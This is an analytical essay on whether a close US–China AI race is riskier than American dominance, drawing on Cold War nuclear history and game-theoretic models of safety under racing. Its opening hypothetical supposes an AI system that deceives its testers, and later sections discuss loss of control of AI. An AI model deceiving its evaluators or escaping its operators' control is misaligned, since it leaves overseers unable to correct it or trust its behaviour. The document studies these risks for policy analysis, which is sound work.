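# Is the US–China AI race more dangerous with a close rival than under American dominance?

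## What a close rival, a dominant leader and a race mean

The United States and China build nearly all of the world's most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems, and the United States is ahead. People who study the risks of AI disagree about whether a large or a small American lead is safer for the world. Some argue that having China close behind forces both countries to cut corners on safety. Others reply that American companies race one another whatever China does, and that a United States without a rival would create other dangers.

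Suppose an American laboratory finds that its newest system deceives the people who test it, and that a repair will take six months. If the nearest Chinese laboratory is two years behind, the American one can stop to make the repair and still be eighteen months ahead. If the Chinese laboratory is three months behind, it catches up halfway through the repair and is three months ahead by the end, perhaps with the same flaw in its own system. The American managers then have a reason to settle for a partial fix. The claim that a lead gives a laboratory time for safety work therefore depends on whether the lead is longer than the pause that the work requires.

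But the case leaves out several possibilities. A second American laboratory may be two weeks behind the first, in which case the lead over China would hardly affect the decision. The leader may choose not to use any of its lead for repairs. And a country two years ahead in a technology this powerful might do things to other countries, or to its own citizens, that it would not dare do with a close rival.

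### Three worlds

The frontier consists of the most capable AI systems at a given time, including unreleased ones. In a unipolar world, one country, here the United States, is far ahead of all others in AI. In a bipolar world, two countries are near the frontier, and in a multipolar world, three or more are. Scholars of international relations use these terms for the number of great powers. Writers on AI use them more loosely, and often say "multipolar" when they mean only that the United States has a close rival, which is strictly a bipolar world.

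By the strict count, AI in 2026 looks bipolar. Al Majalla's *Why the race to AI dominance has echoes of the Cold War* (2026) describes a race between two countries and leaves open whether investment by Europe, India and the Gulf states in their own AI will add a third competitor. According to the article, six smaller countries built nuclear weapons during the Cold War without ending the dominance of the two superpowers. Toft (2025), in *From Unipolarity to Bipolarity*, sees the same shift from one power to two in world politics generally.

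All these terms describe where countries stand relative to each other. Even if the United States were two years ahead of China, four American companies could be within weeks of one another, so AI development could still be rushed in a unipolar world.

A country or company races when it develops AI faster than it otherwise would because of what a rival is doing, or what it believes the rival is doing, even if that belief is wrong. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who says the story of a Chinese dash for superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". If he is right, pushing China further back would not end the race as long as Americans still believed that story.

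### Three dangers

*Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) uses "loss of control" for cases where AI systems act largely on their own and their operators cannot reliably predict, constrain or override what the systems pursue. A close rival could make this more likely by leaving less time to fix problems. Even if nobody hurried, the risk could rise because more countries would be in a position to lose control. Rendall and colleagues cite the "unilateralist's curse": when several parties can each take a dangerous step, the least cautious one determines the outcome. If every country at the frontier ran an independent 5% risk of losing control (a figure chosen only for illustration), the total risk would be 5% with one country, nearly 10% with two and about 14% with three. The risks are probably not independent, since developers copy one another's methods. A longer lead also only delays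 the second country's risk. If China is two years behind, it reaches the same dangerous point two years later, unless the leader has by then stopped it or given it a solution. Rendall and colleagues think other states would probably adopt a solution that one state found and shared.

The risk of war or sabotage between states, however, may be lower with a close rival than with a distant one. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) start from two assumptions that advocates of racing also make, that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage and that governments know this and act rationally. A government that sees its rival nearing such an advantage then has reason to attack the rival's data centres and chip factories before the work is complete, using cyberattacks or conventional weapons. It would hold back only if it did not understand what was coming,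 if the project stayed secret, or if it thought it could still win. It could think that only in a close race, so the danger would seem greatest when one side is visibly pulling away.

Rendall and colleagues give reasons to doubt that the attack would come. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and neither country would lightly strike a nuclear power over apparently harmless research, though the United States did risk nuclear war over the missiles in Cuba. They also identify a hazard that applies more to a near tie than to a runaway lead. Nobody can count AI the way they count planes or missiles, so two governments could each enter a war expecting to win.

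The remaining danger is that the winner abuses its power. A decisive strategic advantage is a lead large enough to dominate all rivals. Katzke and Futerman argue that a system able to provide one abroad would also give whoever controls it unprecedented power at home, probably more than democratic checks could contain. A close rival might restrain how the leader treats other countries, but it is less clear that a rival would protect the leader's own citizens, because racing encourages secrecy and haste, which keep the public out of decision-making.

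The "triple risk" described by Rendall and colleagues in October 2026 divides the dangers differently: a rival overtakes the United States, the race triggers a war, or humanity loses control of AI. War and loss of control appear in both lists. Being overtaken is a danger to the United States mainly because of what China might do once ahead, so it amounts to abuse of power by a Chinese winner. The paper covers abuse by an American winner only in a remark that a monopoly could empower "internal dictators". Comparing a close rival with American dominance requires the broader category of abuse by whichever country wins, because a list that counts only Chinese victory as a harm assumes that American dominance carries no such risk.

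Two people could agree on every mechanism above and still disagree about how close a rival they want China to be, if one thinks loss of control is by far the most likely catastrophe and the other mostly fears a permanent autocracy in Washington or Beijing.

### The alternative world

How much danger a close rival adds depends on what would have happened without one. Suppose competition among American companies alone would produce some hazardous capability in 24 months, and with China close behind it takes 23. China then shortens the timeline by one month. If the American companies would have taken 36 months on their own, China shortens it by 13. In both cases, people watching the race would see companies moving fast and hear everybody mention China, so they couldn't tell from this how much difference China was making.

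A close rival could still add danger through politics. Rendall and colleagues note that opponents of AI regulation, including the Trump administration, cite the risk of losing ground to competitors. A close China might therefore lead the United States to give up some safety rules, even if it did not make any laboratory work faster. That fear may not justify giving up the rules. Scott Alexander's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* (2025) estimates that the safety laws then under discussion would add 1–2% to the cost of training a model, which would reduce a tenfold American advantage in computing power to about 9.8-fold. Here too, the loss of a rule counts as an effect of Chinese competition only if Congress would otherwise have passed it.

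Even if American dominance left China two years behind in AI, China would still have a large economy, an army and nuclear weapons, and it could still attack, bargain or catch up.

### Two ways to count a lead

People measure the American lead in months of model progress or as the ratio of American to Chinese compute, the computing power available to train and run AI systems.

The research institute Epoch AI measures the gap in months, using an index that places models on a single scale of capability. It found that since 2023 Chinese models have been an average of seven months behind American ones, with the gap ranging from four to fourteen months. These figures are less exact than they look, because scores rise in jumps as new models come out. OpenAI's o1 scored 142.7 in mid-December 2024, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 144.6 at the end of March 2025. A Chinese model released in mid-October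 2025 with a score of 144 would have been ten months behind if measured from o1, the American model just below it, but six and a half if measured from Gemini, just above it. The blogger scaling01, in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, prefers to draw a smooth line through each country's scores and measure the gap between the lines.

The length of a lead in months also depends on the speed of progress. Epoch AI found that the frontier rose by 14 points a year after the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, against 6 points a year for other models. A gap of 7 points is 14 months at the slower pace and 6 months at the faster one. So a leader whose progress accelerates can pull further ahead in capability while its lead in months gets shorter. This could matter a great deal under recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems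 do a growing share of building their successors.

The published figures do not agree either. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* put the 2026 gap at two to three months. Stanford University's AI Index called it "effectively closed", with the best American model 2.7% ahead, according to Business Today (2026). That percentage is a difference in scores and does not correspond to a fixed number of months.

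The two countries look much further apart in compute. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) put the United States at 77% of computing capacity and China at 12%, a ratio of about six, though elsewhere it rounds the advantage to ten. The size of this gap also depends on what one counts. Alexander cites a projection that in 2026 the United States will add 31 times as much new compute as China if nobody smuggles chips, and 10 times as much if smuggling continues at its usual rate. Brookings compares the $650 billion that four American companies planned to spend in 2026 with the $53 billion that Alibaba planned to spend over three years, although that sets four firms against one.

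The counts can differ because training one excellent model takes only part of a country's compute. RAND compares chips to production lines, since a manufacturer with few lines can still make a flagship product, but not many products at once or in large numbers. China can come close to the frontier by concentrating its chips on a few models, but it cannot support as many leading companies, run as many experiments or run as many copies of a model as the United States. Copying narrows the gap in models further. By Alexander's conversion, a tenfold compute advantage should be worth one to two years, well above the seven months that Epoch AI measured. One likely reason for the difference is that advances made in one country soon spread to the other or are stolen. Distillation, which trains one model on the outputs of a stronger one, also lets developers follow the leaders cheaply.

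The lead in months is more relevant to the laboratory that needs six months for a repair, although a rival that relies partly on copying will slow down when the leader stops. Compute may be the better measure of which country could dominate the other, because it limits how many AI workers a country can assign to research, industry or war. The balance between the same two countries can be bipolar by one measure and close to unipolar by the other.

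### One great power, two or many

International relations scholars have an older dispute about how many great powers best keep the peace. Kenneth Waltz (1988), in *The Origins of War in Neorealist Theory*, argued that two great powers keep the peace better than many, because each knows whom it has to watch. William Wohlforth (1999), in *The Stability of a Unipolar World*, argued that a single great power does too, because no other state can hope to win a contest against it. Nuno Monteiro (2011), in *Unrest Assured*, objected that having a single great power rules out only war between great powers, since that power can still fight small states, and other states can fight one another if it withdraws.

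The historical record does not settle whether war is less likely under one dominant power (unipolarity) than between close rivals. By Monteiro's count, great powers spent 16% of their years at war from 1946 to 1989 and 59% from 1990 to 2011. But the second figure covers only the United States, which was at war for thirteen of those twenty-two years, and Monteiro considers the period too short for a test. Terhalle (2011) replied in *Is Unipolarity Peaceful?* that unipolarity is more peaceful than theorists predict.

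Some of this applies to AI. Waltz describes how a state that arms for its own defence alarms its neighbour, whose response then confirms the first state's fears. This mechanism does not require the weapons to be missiles. Waltz adds in *Structural Realism after the Cold War* (2000) that uncertainty about who can do what multiplies as the number of powers grows. Going from two governments to five, for example, raises the number of pairs that want to check on each other's AI projects from one to ten.

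Waltz's ranking of mistakes applies poorly to an AI race. He wrote that the danger with many powers is miscalculation, and with two it is overreaction. He thought overreaction the lesser evil because at worst it "costs only money for unnecessary arms" and perhaps some limited wars. In an AI race, overreaction means building a system before its developers can make it safe, and the system itself may be dangerous. Rendall and colleagues quote a warning by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Aleksandr Wang that officials might tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control if the alternative were to lag behind a rival. Waltz's case for two powers may hold for war, but it does not address loss of control.

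Two of Waltz's other conditions also fit the AI race poorly. He thought it helped that the American and Soviet economies had few ties, whereas much of the world's supply of advanced chips comes from Taiwan, where a war between the United States and China would be most likely to start. He also treats each state as a single actor that wants to survive. But private companies build American AI and have their own reasons to hurry, so we can't tell from a theory of states whether the United States would still race without a close rival.

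Monteiro's theory of a unipolar world, one with a single great power, applies only if the leader cannot control everybody else. If it can, the system is a hierarchy and the theory no longer applies. A decisive strategic advantage from AI would give the leader that control, so neither the peace Wohlforth expects nor the small wars Monteiro expects offers much guidance about what would follow. A smaller American lead might not make the world unipolar in their sense. Monteiro does not count the years from 1945 to 1949 as unipolar, although only the United States had the atomic bomb, because the Soviet Union had stronger conventional forces on the Eurasian landmass.

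## The atomic precedent, 1945–1972: monopoly, parity and arms control

Monteiro does not count 1945 to 1949 as unipolar, but the atomic bomb is still the only decisive weapon the United States has held alone before having to live with a near equal. It built the bomb in a secret wartime programme, the Manhattan Project, and no other country had one until the Soviet Union tested its own in August 1949. For about twenty years after that test, the Soviet Union was well behind in the means of using the bomb against America. The Cuban missile crisis happened in this period. The two countries' long-range missile forces became comparable only around 1970.

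### Building on without a German bomb

Fear of a German bomb drove the American project at first. In June 1942 the physicist Arthur Compton, who ran the project's Chicago laboratory, warned that Germany might be dropping atomic bombs on the United States in 1943, a year before the first American ones were expected. The historian Wellerstein (2015), in *When did the Allies know there wasn't a German bomb?*, points out that Compton had seen no intelligence on the German effort. He assumed that German physicists knew what he knew, which supported his case for speeding up American work. That summer the Americans moved from research to production. At about the same time, the Germans concluded that a bomb would take more effort than they could spare and that nobody else was likely to succeed either.

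The Allies learned this slowly. By the end of 1943 British intelligence thought the German programme was making no real progress. General Leslie Groves, who directed the Manhattan Project, replied that he could not treat this as final while any doubt remained. Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War, told a few congressmen in February 1944 that the country was probably in a race, but by June he was describing the race in the past tense. In November, eight months before the first American test, the scientific head of Alsos, the mission that searched captured laboratories, concluded that Germany had no bomb and would not have one soon. According to Wellerstein, Joseph Rotblat was the only scientist to leave the Los Alamos laboratory once the German threat had gone.

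This is weaker evidence for racing alone than it may seem, because the United States was still fighting Japan. Wellerstein describes a gradual change of purpose, from deterring a German bomb to striking a country that had none. The Soviet Union was also emerging as a rival. The U.S. Army's *Alsos Mission seizes French government arsenal, September 1944* reports that, soon after the fighting in Europe ended, the Alsos team entered a German town the night before Soviet troops were due and took away an appreciable part of the world's radium.

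The Manhattan Project continued after Germany's defeat, but without the fear of Germany the Americans would probably have started later or worked more slowly. If AI development works the same way, losing Chinese competition now would slow American companies less than never having faced it would have.

### An offer from the only country with the bomb

American officials disagreed about how long their monopoly would last. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) report in *International Control of Powerful Technology* that two senior science advisers, Vannevar Bush and James Conant, told Stimson in 1944 that other countries could catch up within four years. According to the historian Houghton, the later consensus among American experts was that the Soviet Union would not have a bomb before 1953. Zaidi and Dafoe think this confidence was one reason so few people in Washington worried about an arms race or strongly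 supported international control.

The Acheson–Lilienthal Report, issued by the State Department in March 1946, proposed that an international authority own the world's uranium mines and run every dangerous atomic plant, on the grounds that inspections alone would not be enough. President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the American proposal to the United Nations. Baruch left mining and refining largely to private industry, added punishments for violators, and insisted that no great power could veto them in the Security Council.

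*The Baruch Plan* (1946) proposed that countries first agree on a charter for the international authority. An early job for the authority would be to survey all uranium and thorium deposits, and its inspectors would have free access to every member country. It would take over the dangerous plants in stages. The United States would stop making bombs, dispose of its existing ones and give the authority its full knowledge of how to make them only once the whole system was working, with penalties in force.

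Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, replied five days later by proposing nearly the reverse sequence. His plan would have banned atomic weapons at once and required their owners to destroy them within three months of the treaty taking effect. Each country would punish its own violators, and the veto would stay. The United States would have disarmed before it had any reliable way to check on other countries.

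Henry Wallace, Truman's commerce secretary, identified the problem with the order of steps in the American plan. The Soviet Union, he observed in a passage quoted by Zaidi and Dafoe, had only two cards, American ignorance of its atomic research and of its uranium. Baruch was asking it to reveal both before the United States decided whether to continue. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a hidden American veto, because the United States could stop partway through, having given up very little. Even full compliance would have left the two countries unequal, because American engineers would still have known from experience how to build a bomb, while Soviet engineers would have had to stop before they learned.

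The Soviet foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, denounced the plan as a way to keep the American monopoly. But fairer terms might not have saved it. In the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, the historian David Holloway notes that Stalin had begun a crash programme to build the bomb in August 1945, ten months before Baruch presented the plan. Gromyko said decades later that he was certain Stalin would never have given it up. Zaidi and Dafoe also doubt that any inspection scheme could have satisfied Washington without Moscow seeing it as a threat to the Soviet Union's existence. By the time the UN's atomic commission voted in December 1946, both governments were negotiating mainly for propaganda. Ten members voted in favour, the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, and the Soviet veto in the Security Council blocked the plan.

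The Soviet Union, which had no bomb, could therefore block an agreement but could not get one it wanted. Its one success was a resolution on arms reduction that used most of Molotov's wording. A General Assembly committee passed it unanimously that same month, but American bomb production continued.

The monopoly was not much use to the Americans in negotiations either. Zaidi and Dafoe write that Secretary of State James Byrnes began as a hawk but came to support international control in late 1945, after he realised that having the bomb was not helping him in talks with the Soviets.

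### Striking while ahead

Some people wanted to use the advantage before it disappeared. Groves wrote in early 1946 that if the United States were ruthlessly realistic, it would destroy any unfriendly country's capacity to make atomic weapons before that country became a threat. The philosopher Bertrand Russell argued in the late 1940s that the West should threaten the Soviet Union with war unless it accepted international control. In August 1950, a year after the first Soviet test, Navy Secretary Francis Matthews said in a speech that the United States should be willing to start a war to compel cooperation for peace. Truman's administration disowned the speech.

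No president adopted the idea, which faced practical as well as moral obstacles. The United States had fewer than 20 bombs in 1947, and the Soviet army could have overrun much of Europe. The practical obstacles are a reason to doubt that a lead in one technology, even a monopoly, translates directly into domination.

Katzke and Futerman expect the country that is falling behind in AI to attack or sabotage the leader. In the 1940s, by contrast, people in the leading country proposed attacking the follower because they expected to lose their advantage, while the Soviet Union had little that could reach an American bomb factory. Because both sides can use cyberattacks, an AI race could tempt both the leader and the follower to attack.

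Zaidi and Dafoe write that the first Soviet atomic test, in 1949, stimulated the United States to develop the far more powerful hydrogen bomb, which it tested in November 1952. This is probably the clearest case in the atomic story of a narrower gap making a race faster. But American bomb production was already rising quickly under the monopoly, partly because the United States needed to counter Soviet ground forces. Mateusz, writing for Convergence Analysis, a group that studies AI risk, argues that the Manhattan Project and the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki caused the Soviet Union to build its arsenal, and that an American dash for AI could provoke China in the same way. "Accelerated" would be more accurate than "caused", because a Soviet programme existed before Hiroshima.

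### The missile gap

In August 1957 the Soviet Union announced a successful test of an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), a rocket that could carry a nuclear warhead to the United States. Eighteen months later the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, said his country had organised mass production of ICBMs. American intelligence agencies had few sources inside the Soviet Union and projected a large force. *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, a CIA history edited by Bird and Bird, compares an estimate drafted in late 1959 with the number of launchers that later analysis found.

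| Date | Actual launchers | Joint estimate | Air Force estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-1960 | 4 | 35 | 35 |
| Mid-1961 | 4 | 140–200 | 185 |
| Mid-1962 | 38 | 250–350 | 385 |
| Mid-1963 | 91 | 350–450 | 640 |

The Soviets had found their first ICBM too cumbersome to deploy widely and were waiting for a better one. American analysts knew that tests were continuing and took this as a sign that deployment would follow. The Air Force, which stood to gain most from a large Soviet threat, made the highest estimates, and by 1960 the Army and Navy were making much lower ones. In an interview published by the National Security Archive, Robert McNamara recalled that leaked Air Force figures reached John F. Kennedy, who used them in his presidential campaign. After becoming Kennedy's defence secretary, McNamara took about three weeks to learn that the figures were wrong.

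Satellites settled the question. The first fully successful one, in August 1960, returned more usable photographs of the Soviet Union than all 24 flights of the U-2 spy plane. In September 1961 the intelligence agencies cut their estimate of Soviet launchers to between 10 and 25 in *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961), which the State Department later published. The Air Force still estimated about 50. Bird and Bird write that by then the missile gap had favoured the United States for some time, perhaps since 1959.

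So the United States had started or sped up about a dozen strategic weapons programmes at once against a mostly imaginary threat. This is at least one precedent for Ó hÉigeartaigh's complaint about claims of a Chinese dash for superintelligence. But American experts had earlier underestimated the Soviets, who tested an atomic bomb almost four years sooner than expected, so the history gives no general rule for correcting today's estimates of China.

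The American buildup after the correction may be more relevant to AI. In his *NATO Ministerial Meeting Remarks* (1963), McNamara told the allies that the number of warheads in the American alert force had more than doubled in 24 months. By 1967 the United States had 1,000 Minuteman missiles, 656 missile launchers on submarines and about 600 long-range bombers, according to his speech *Mutual Deterrence* (1967). An intelligence estimate, *Soviet Capabilities for Strategic Attack* (October 1963), had found no sign that the Soviets were trying to match American numbers. McNamara explained that security depended on assuming "a worst plausible case". A planner who follows that rule can keep building even with a large lead, because the lead might be smaller than it looks.

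That counts against assuming that a leader will use a long lead to slow down. But the United States still had a rival in the race. The Soviet Union had 250 to 300 launchers for medium-range missiles in 1961, most of them within reach of Europe, and was building ICBMs in earnest by 1963.

### From Cuba to the 1972 agreements

The dates of the Cold War don't fit well with the view that American superiority brought danger and parity brought treaties. In October 1962 the United States discovered Soviet missiles in Cuba, and the two countries came closer to nuclear war than at any other time. The Soviet Union had 38 ICBM launchers that summer. Historians commonly explain the deployment partly as a quick way to put American cities within reach of medium-range missiles, which the Soviets had in quantity. Khrushchev also wanted to protect the Cuban government. McNamara, interviewed for the American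 Archive of Public Broadcasting's *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age* (1986), said he did not believe the missiles changed the military balance but thought them politically unacceptable.

On this reading, the most dangerous moment came when a follower that was well behind, but no longer helpless, tried to close the gap quickly. This complicates both the case for keeping China close behind and the case for keeping it far behind. A leader trying to preserve its lead may face repeated attempts of this kind.

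The crisis led to two modest agreements. In June 1963 the governments set up a direct teletype link, the "hotline", because messages between the leaders had taken hours to arrive during the crisis. In August they and Britain signed a treaty that banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water but still allowed them underground. Parity cannot explain the test ban, since, according to Time's *Defense*, McNamara told senators that the United States would maintain or even increase its superiority under the treaty.

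By 1963 the Soviet Union also had tests of its own to give up, as it had not in 1946, so the United States could get Soviet restraint in exchange for its own. The bargain needed no inspectors on Soviet soil, because other countries could detect explosions in the atmosphere from a distance. To have a say, a country may need only enough of the technology that a rival will accept limits in return for its restraint, which is much less than parity.

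Limits on the missiles themselves are better evidence that parity matters. In January 1964 President Johnson proposed to explore a verified freeze on strategic weapons. The Soviet Union, which the freeze would have left far behind, turned it down. The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) began in 1969, after a large Soviet build-up, and produced two agreements in Moscow in May 1972. An interim agreement froze the number of launchers for five years, at 1,054 American ICBMs and about 1,618 Soviet ones. The United States kept more bombers and more warheads. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty allowed each country two defensive sites, with at most 100 interceptors at each. The reasoning was that a country would build more missiles if its rival could shoot most of them down.

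The Soviet government refused a freeze when it was behind the United States and accepted one when the two were roughly level. The United States seems unlikely to have agreed to similar limits on its own forces in 1964 if the Soviets had offered nothing in return.

But other things had changed too. Satellites could now count launchers, which removed much of the conflict over inspection that had helped defeat the Baruch Plan. The United States was stuck in Vietnam, the Soviet Union had fought China on their shared border in 1969, and both superpowers wanted to save money. The agreements did not limit the number of warheads on each missile, and both countries later added thousands. A study that the U.S. Congress published in 1972 said only that the agreements had set limits "at least for a time".

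### How far the comparison carries

Zaidi and Dafoe warn that the early atomic years are a single case, and that one large shock could have changed the outcome. They advise readers to learn more from how officials reasoned and bargained than from the outcome itself. They also list several ways in which AI differs from nuclear technology.

Governments owned the atomic programmes, so they could carry out a treaty by giving orders. But private companies develop most AI, so a government would have to bind its own companies to whatever it promised abroad.

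The bomb was also harder to copy than AI, though not as hard as Americans hoped. In August 1945 the United States published the Smyth Report, an official account of how the bomb worked, with Groves's approval. The Soviet secret police printed 30,000 copies in translation. Soviet officials compared two editions and noticed that Groves had removed a passage about an unexpected reactor problem from the second. But to build a bomb, the Soviets still needed uranium and huge plants. A follower in AI also needs chips and power, but it can learn a good deal from using the leader's product.

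AI capability is also harder to measure than missile numbers. Even though missiles needed large fixed sites and many construction workers, American analysts projected at least 140 Soviet launchers when there were four. They could correct the estimate from satellite photographs because launchers are visible and those of the same type are about equally dangerous. Satellite photographs can show a data centre, but not how capable the models inside it are.

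Nuclear weapons have a point of diminishing returns, which is probably the difference from AI that matters most for parity. McNamara calculated that 400 warheads delivered on the Soviet Union would destroy over a third of its population and half of its industry, and American forces on alert carried more than 2,200. Once each side could retaliate on that scale after any attack, falling a few hundred missiles behind changed little, so a freeze was easy to accept. Zaidi and Dafoe see no obvious plateau like this for AI. If a small lead in AI can compound into a large one, two countries that are evenly matched today have less reason to trust a freeze than the superpowers had in 1972, because whoever cheats might gain a great deal before the other notices.

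The atomic case is also of little use for judging the risk of losing control of AI. A bomb does not act on aims of its own, and Zaidi and Dafoe judge its accident risks easier to manage than those of AI. The superpowers could each rush to build thousands of warheads and survive, as long as neither decided to use them.

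## The first mathematical models of an AI race, 2013–2024

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) set out the first mathematical model of a race whose winner might deploy an AI system before making it safe. Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute first released the paper as a technical report, and the journal *AI & Society* published it in 2016. Most later models start from this one and change one or two assumptions.

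### Capability, safety and enmity

Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, c, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. Only the winner's safety matters. With probability s the winner's AI works as intended, and with probability 1 − s it causes a disaster that ruins everybody.

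In the model, a team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the team's enmity. Enmity ranges from 0, when the team does not care who wins, to 1, when it considers a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster. It measures how bad losing the race would be as a fraction of how bad a disaster would be. Somebody who thinks human extinction would be ten times as bad as a Chinese victory therefore has an enmity of 0.1, however much they dislike the Chinese government.

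Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead by L and chooses safety s. The follower can let the leader win, which is worth (1 − e)s to the follower, or undercut the leader by taking few enough precautions to finish first. Since the follower starts L behind, its safety must be slightly more than L below the leader's, so undercutting is worth just under s − L. Undercutting is better only if s − L is greater than (1 − e)s, which simplifies to s > L/e.

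The leader can therefore choose any safety level up to L/e without giving the follower a reason to undercut it. It has no reason to choose less, so it chooses L/e, or 1 if L/e is more than 1. This matches the formula Armstrong and colleagues give. The teams' choices form a Nash equilibrium, meaning neither team can do better by changing only its own choice.

| Lead (L) | Enmity (e) | Leader's safety | Chance of disaster |
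|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.25 | 75% |
| 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.75 | 25% |
| 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.50 | 50% |

If the leader in the top row chose a safety level of 0.5, the follower's expected payoff would be 0.1 from losing and almost 0.3 from undercutting, so it would undercut. The model assumes that disaster is certain if the winner takes no precautions, so the percentages are not forecasts.

In this model, a lead of 1 equals the full setback from complete safety. If complete safety would delay a project by two years, the seven-month average lead that Epoch AI measured would be about 0.29, and with an enmity of 0.8 the leader would choose a safety of 0.36. If the delay were only six months, the same lead would be more than enough for complete safety. So we can't use the model to work out how many months behind a dangerously close rival would be unless we also know how much work safety needs.

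The formula also loosens the rule that a lead must be longer than the pause. When e is below 1, L/e is larger than L, so the leader can spend more than its entire lead on safety. This is possible because the follower also fears a disaster and will not drop every precaution to win.

The extreme case is a dead heat, where L is 0. The leader's safety is then 0 and disaster is certain for any enmity above zero, because each team can win the whole prize by being slightly less careful than the other. Much of the later work is in effect about whether a tie is that bad.

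With more than two teams, the formula uses only the gap between the best two. If both are American, China's distance from them doesn't affect the result. But this depends on Armstrong and colleagues' assumption that every team has the same enmity towards every other. The same calculation can be done for each follower separately. Suppose the second American company is 0.1 behind the leader and has an enmity of 0.2, because it doesn't much mind losing to another American firm. That limits the leader's safety to 0.5. A Chinese company 0.3 behind with an enmity of 0.8 limits it to 0.375, so the Chinese company sets the limit even though it is three times as far behind.

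### More teams and more information

To compare whole races, Armstrong and colleagues draw each team's capability at random between 0 and a maximum, µ. A high µ means that talent and resources decide the race and that cutting corners gains little. They then work out the average risk under different assumptions about what the teams know. With µ at 2 and enmity at 1, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

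| What the teams know | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even their own | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own | 33% | 67% |
| Everybody's | 42% | 67% |

Extra teams increase the danger when every team knows all the teams' capabilities, because the best two are likely to be closer in capability. Extra teams can reduce the danger when each team knows only its own capability, because then only weak teams cut corners, and a weak team is unlikely to beat many rivals. With µ at 5 and enmity at 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 3% to about 1%.

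Ignorance is safest because a team that has no idea where it stands cannot tell whether cutting corners would change who wins. The paper's abstract makes the stronger claim that danger rises with everything the teams learn, but the paper's formulas contain exceptions. For example, with two teams and both µ and enmity at 0.5, the risk is 78% when each team knows only its own capability and 67% when each also knows the other's.

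### Luck and hidden strength

In the original model, the team with the higher score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, add luck, so a higher score only makes winning more likely, by an amount that depends on how "decisive" the race is. By their formula, a team whose score is 0.2 higher wins 55% of the time when decisiveness is 1, 77% when it is 6 and 98% when it is 20. As decisiveness grows without limit, their results approach those of Armstrong and colleagues.

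This changes the result when two states are equally capable. The model's payoffs imply that each chooses a safety of 2 divided by the product of decisiveness and enmity, up to a maximum of 1. With an enmity of 0.8, both are completely safe if decisiveness is 2.5 or lower. At a decisiveness of 5 their safety is 0.5, and at 20 it is 0.125. A close rival is therefore very dangerous only if a small advantage nearly guarantees victory. When luck plays a large part, giving up safety improves a state's chance of winning too little to be worthwhile.

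Luck can also make a race more dangerous, because the follower sometimes wins. In the highly decisive version of the example with a 75% risk, the follower's safety is only 0.05. But Emery-Xu and colleagues find that the states' greater caution usually outweighs this danger, so less decisive races are generally safer.

They expect a race to become more decisive as the technology matures. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb would need ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet physicists were still publishing important results on fission. By 1942 the Americans could forecast fairly accurately how long the remaining work would take, and they spent heavily on it. If AI follows the same path, a gap that is harmless early on could become dangerous later without getting smaller.

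Information about a rival can raise or lower the risk. Two states may compete less if they learn that they are far apart, or sharply cut their precautions if they learn that they are close. In the paper's main example, with an enmity of 0.9, knowing each other's strength makes the race safer if decisiveness is below about 6 and more dangerous if it is higher.

The historical evidence for this is mixed. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that honest Soviet disclosure might have prevented the race over the missile gap, but most of the American build-up came after the United States had learned the truth. Sputnik is a better example, because the Eisenhower administration had given its satellite project low priority and changed course after the Soviet launch in October 1957 showed how close the race was.

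These results also concern rivals with no agreement between them, so they leave out the value of information for checking a treaty like those of 1972.

In the basic version of both models, only the winner can cause a disaster. Emery-Xu and colleagues also try a version in which the loser's carelessness can cause one too, as it could if both states ran dangerous tests during the race. The risk is higher in this version, partly because each state benefits less from its own care. A catastrophic accident at a second-placed Chinese or American laboratory would fit this version better than the basic one.

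### When the follower gambles

Armstrong and colleagues find that risk falls steadily as the lead grows, but Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, find that risk can rise before it falls.

In their model, two states progress through three levels of knowledge about a technology. In each period, each state can wait, deploy the most powerful version it knows how to build, or deploy a weaker version that it understands better. The weaker version is safer but less likely to win. Deployment can end in victory, in a disaster for both states, or in neither, in which case the race continues. At the third level of knowledge, deployment is completely safe.

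The leader can deploy a system as powerful as the follower's at lower risk. In one of the paper's examples, deploying at the limit of one's knowledge carries an 11% risk of disaster, while deploying one level below it carries 1%. A leader at the second level can therefore deploy a basic system at a 1% risk, while a follower at the first level has to accept 11% for a system that is no more powerful. If the follower catches up, it can also deploy the basic system at 1%, so catching up may make it more careful.

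Suppose, as a simplified case, that the follower expects to lose if it waits, and that a hasty deployment has a 30% chance of winning, a 10% chance of disaster and a 60% chance of achieving nothing. If e is the follower's enmity, it gains 0.3e on average from the defeats it avoids and loses 0.1(1 − e) from the disasters that replace defeats, so the gamble is worth taking if e is above 0.25. If the chance of winning is only 2% and the chance of disaster is still 10%, e has to be above 0.83. For a given risk of disaster, a follower with a better chance of winning will take the gamble at a lower level of enmity.

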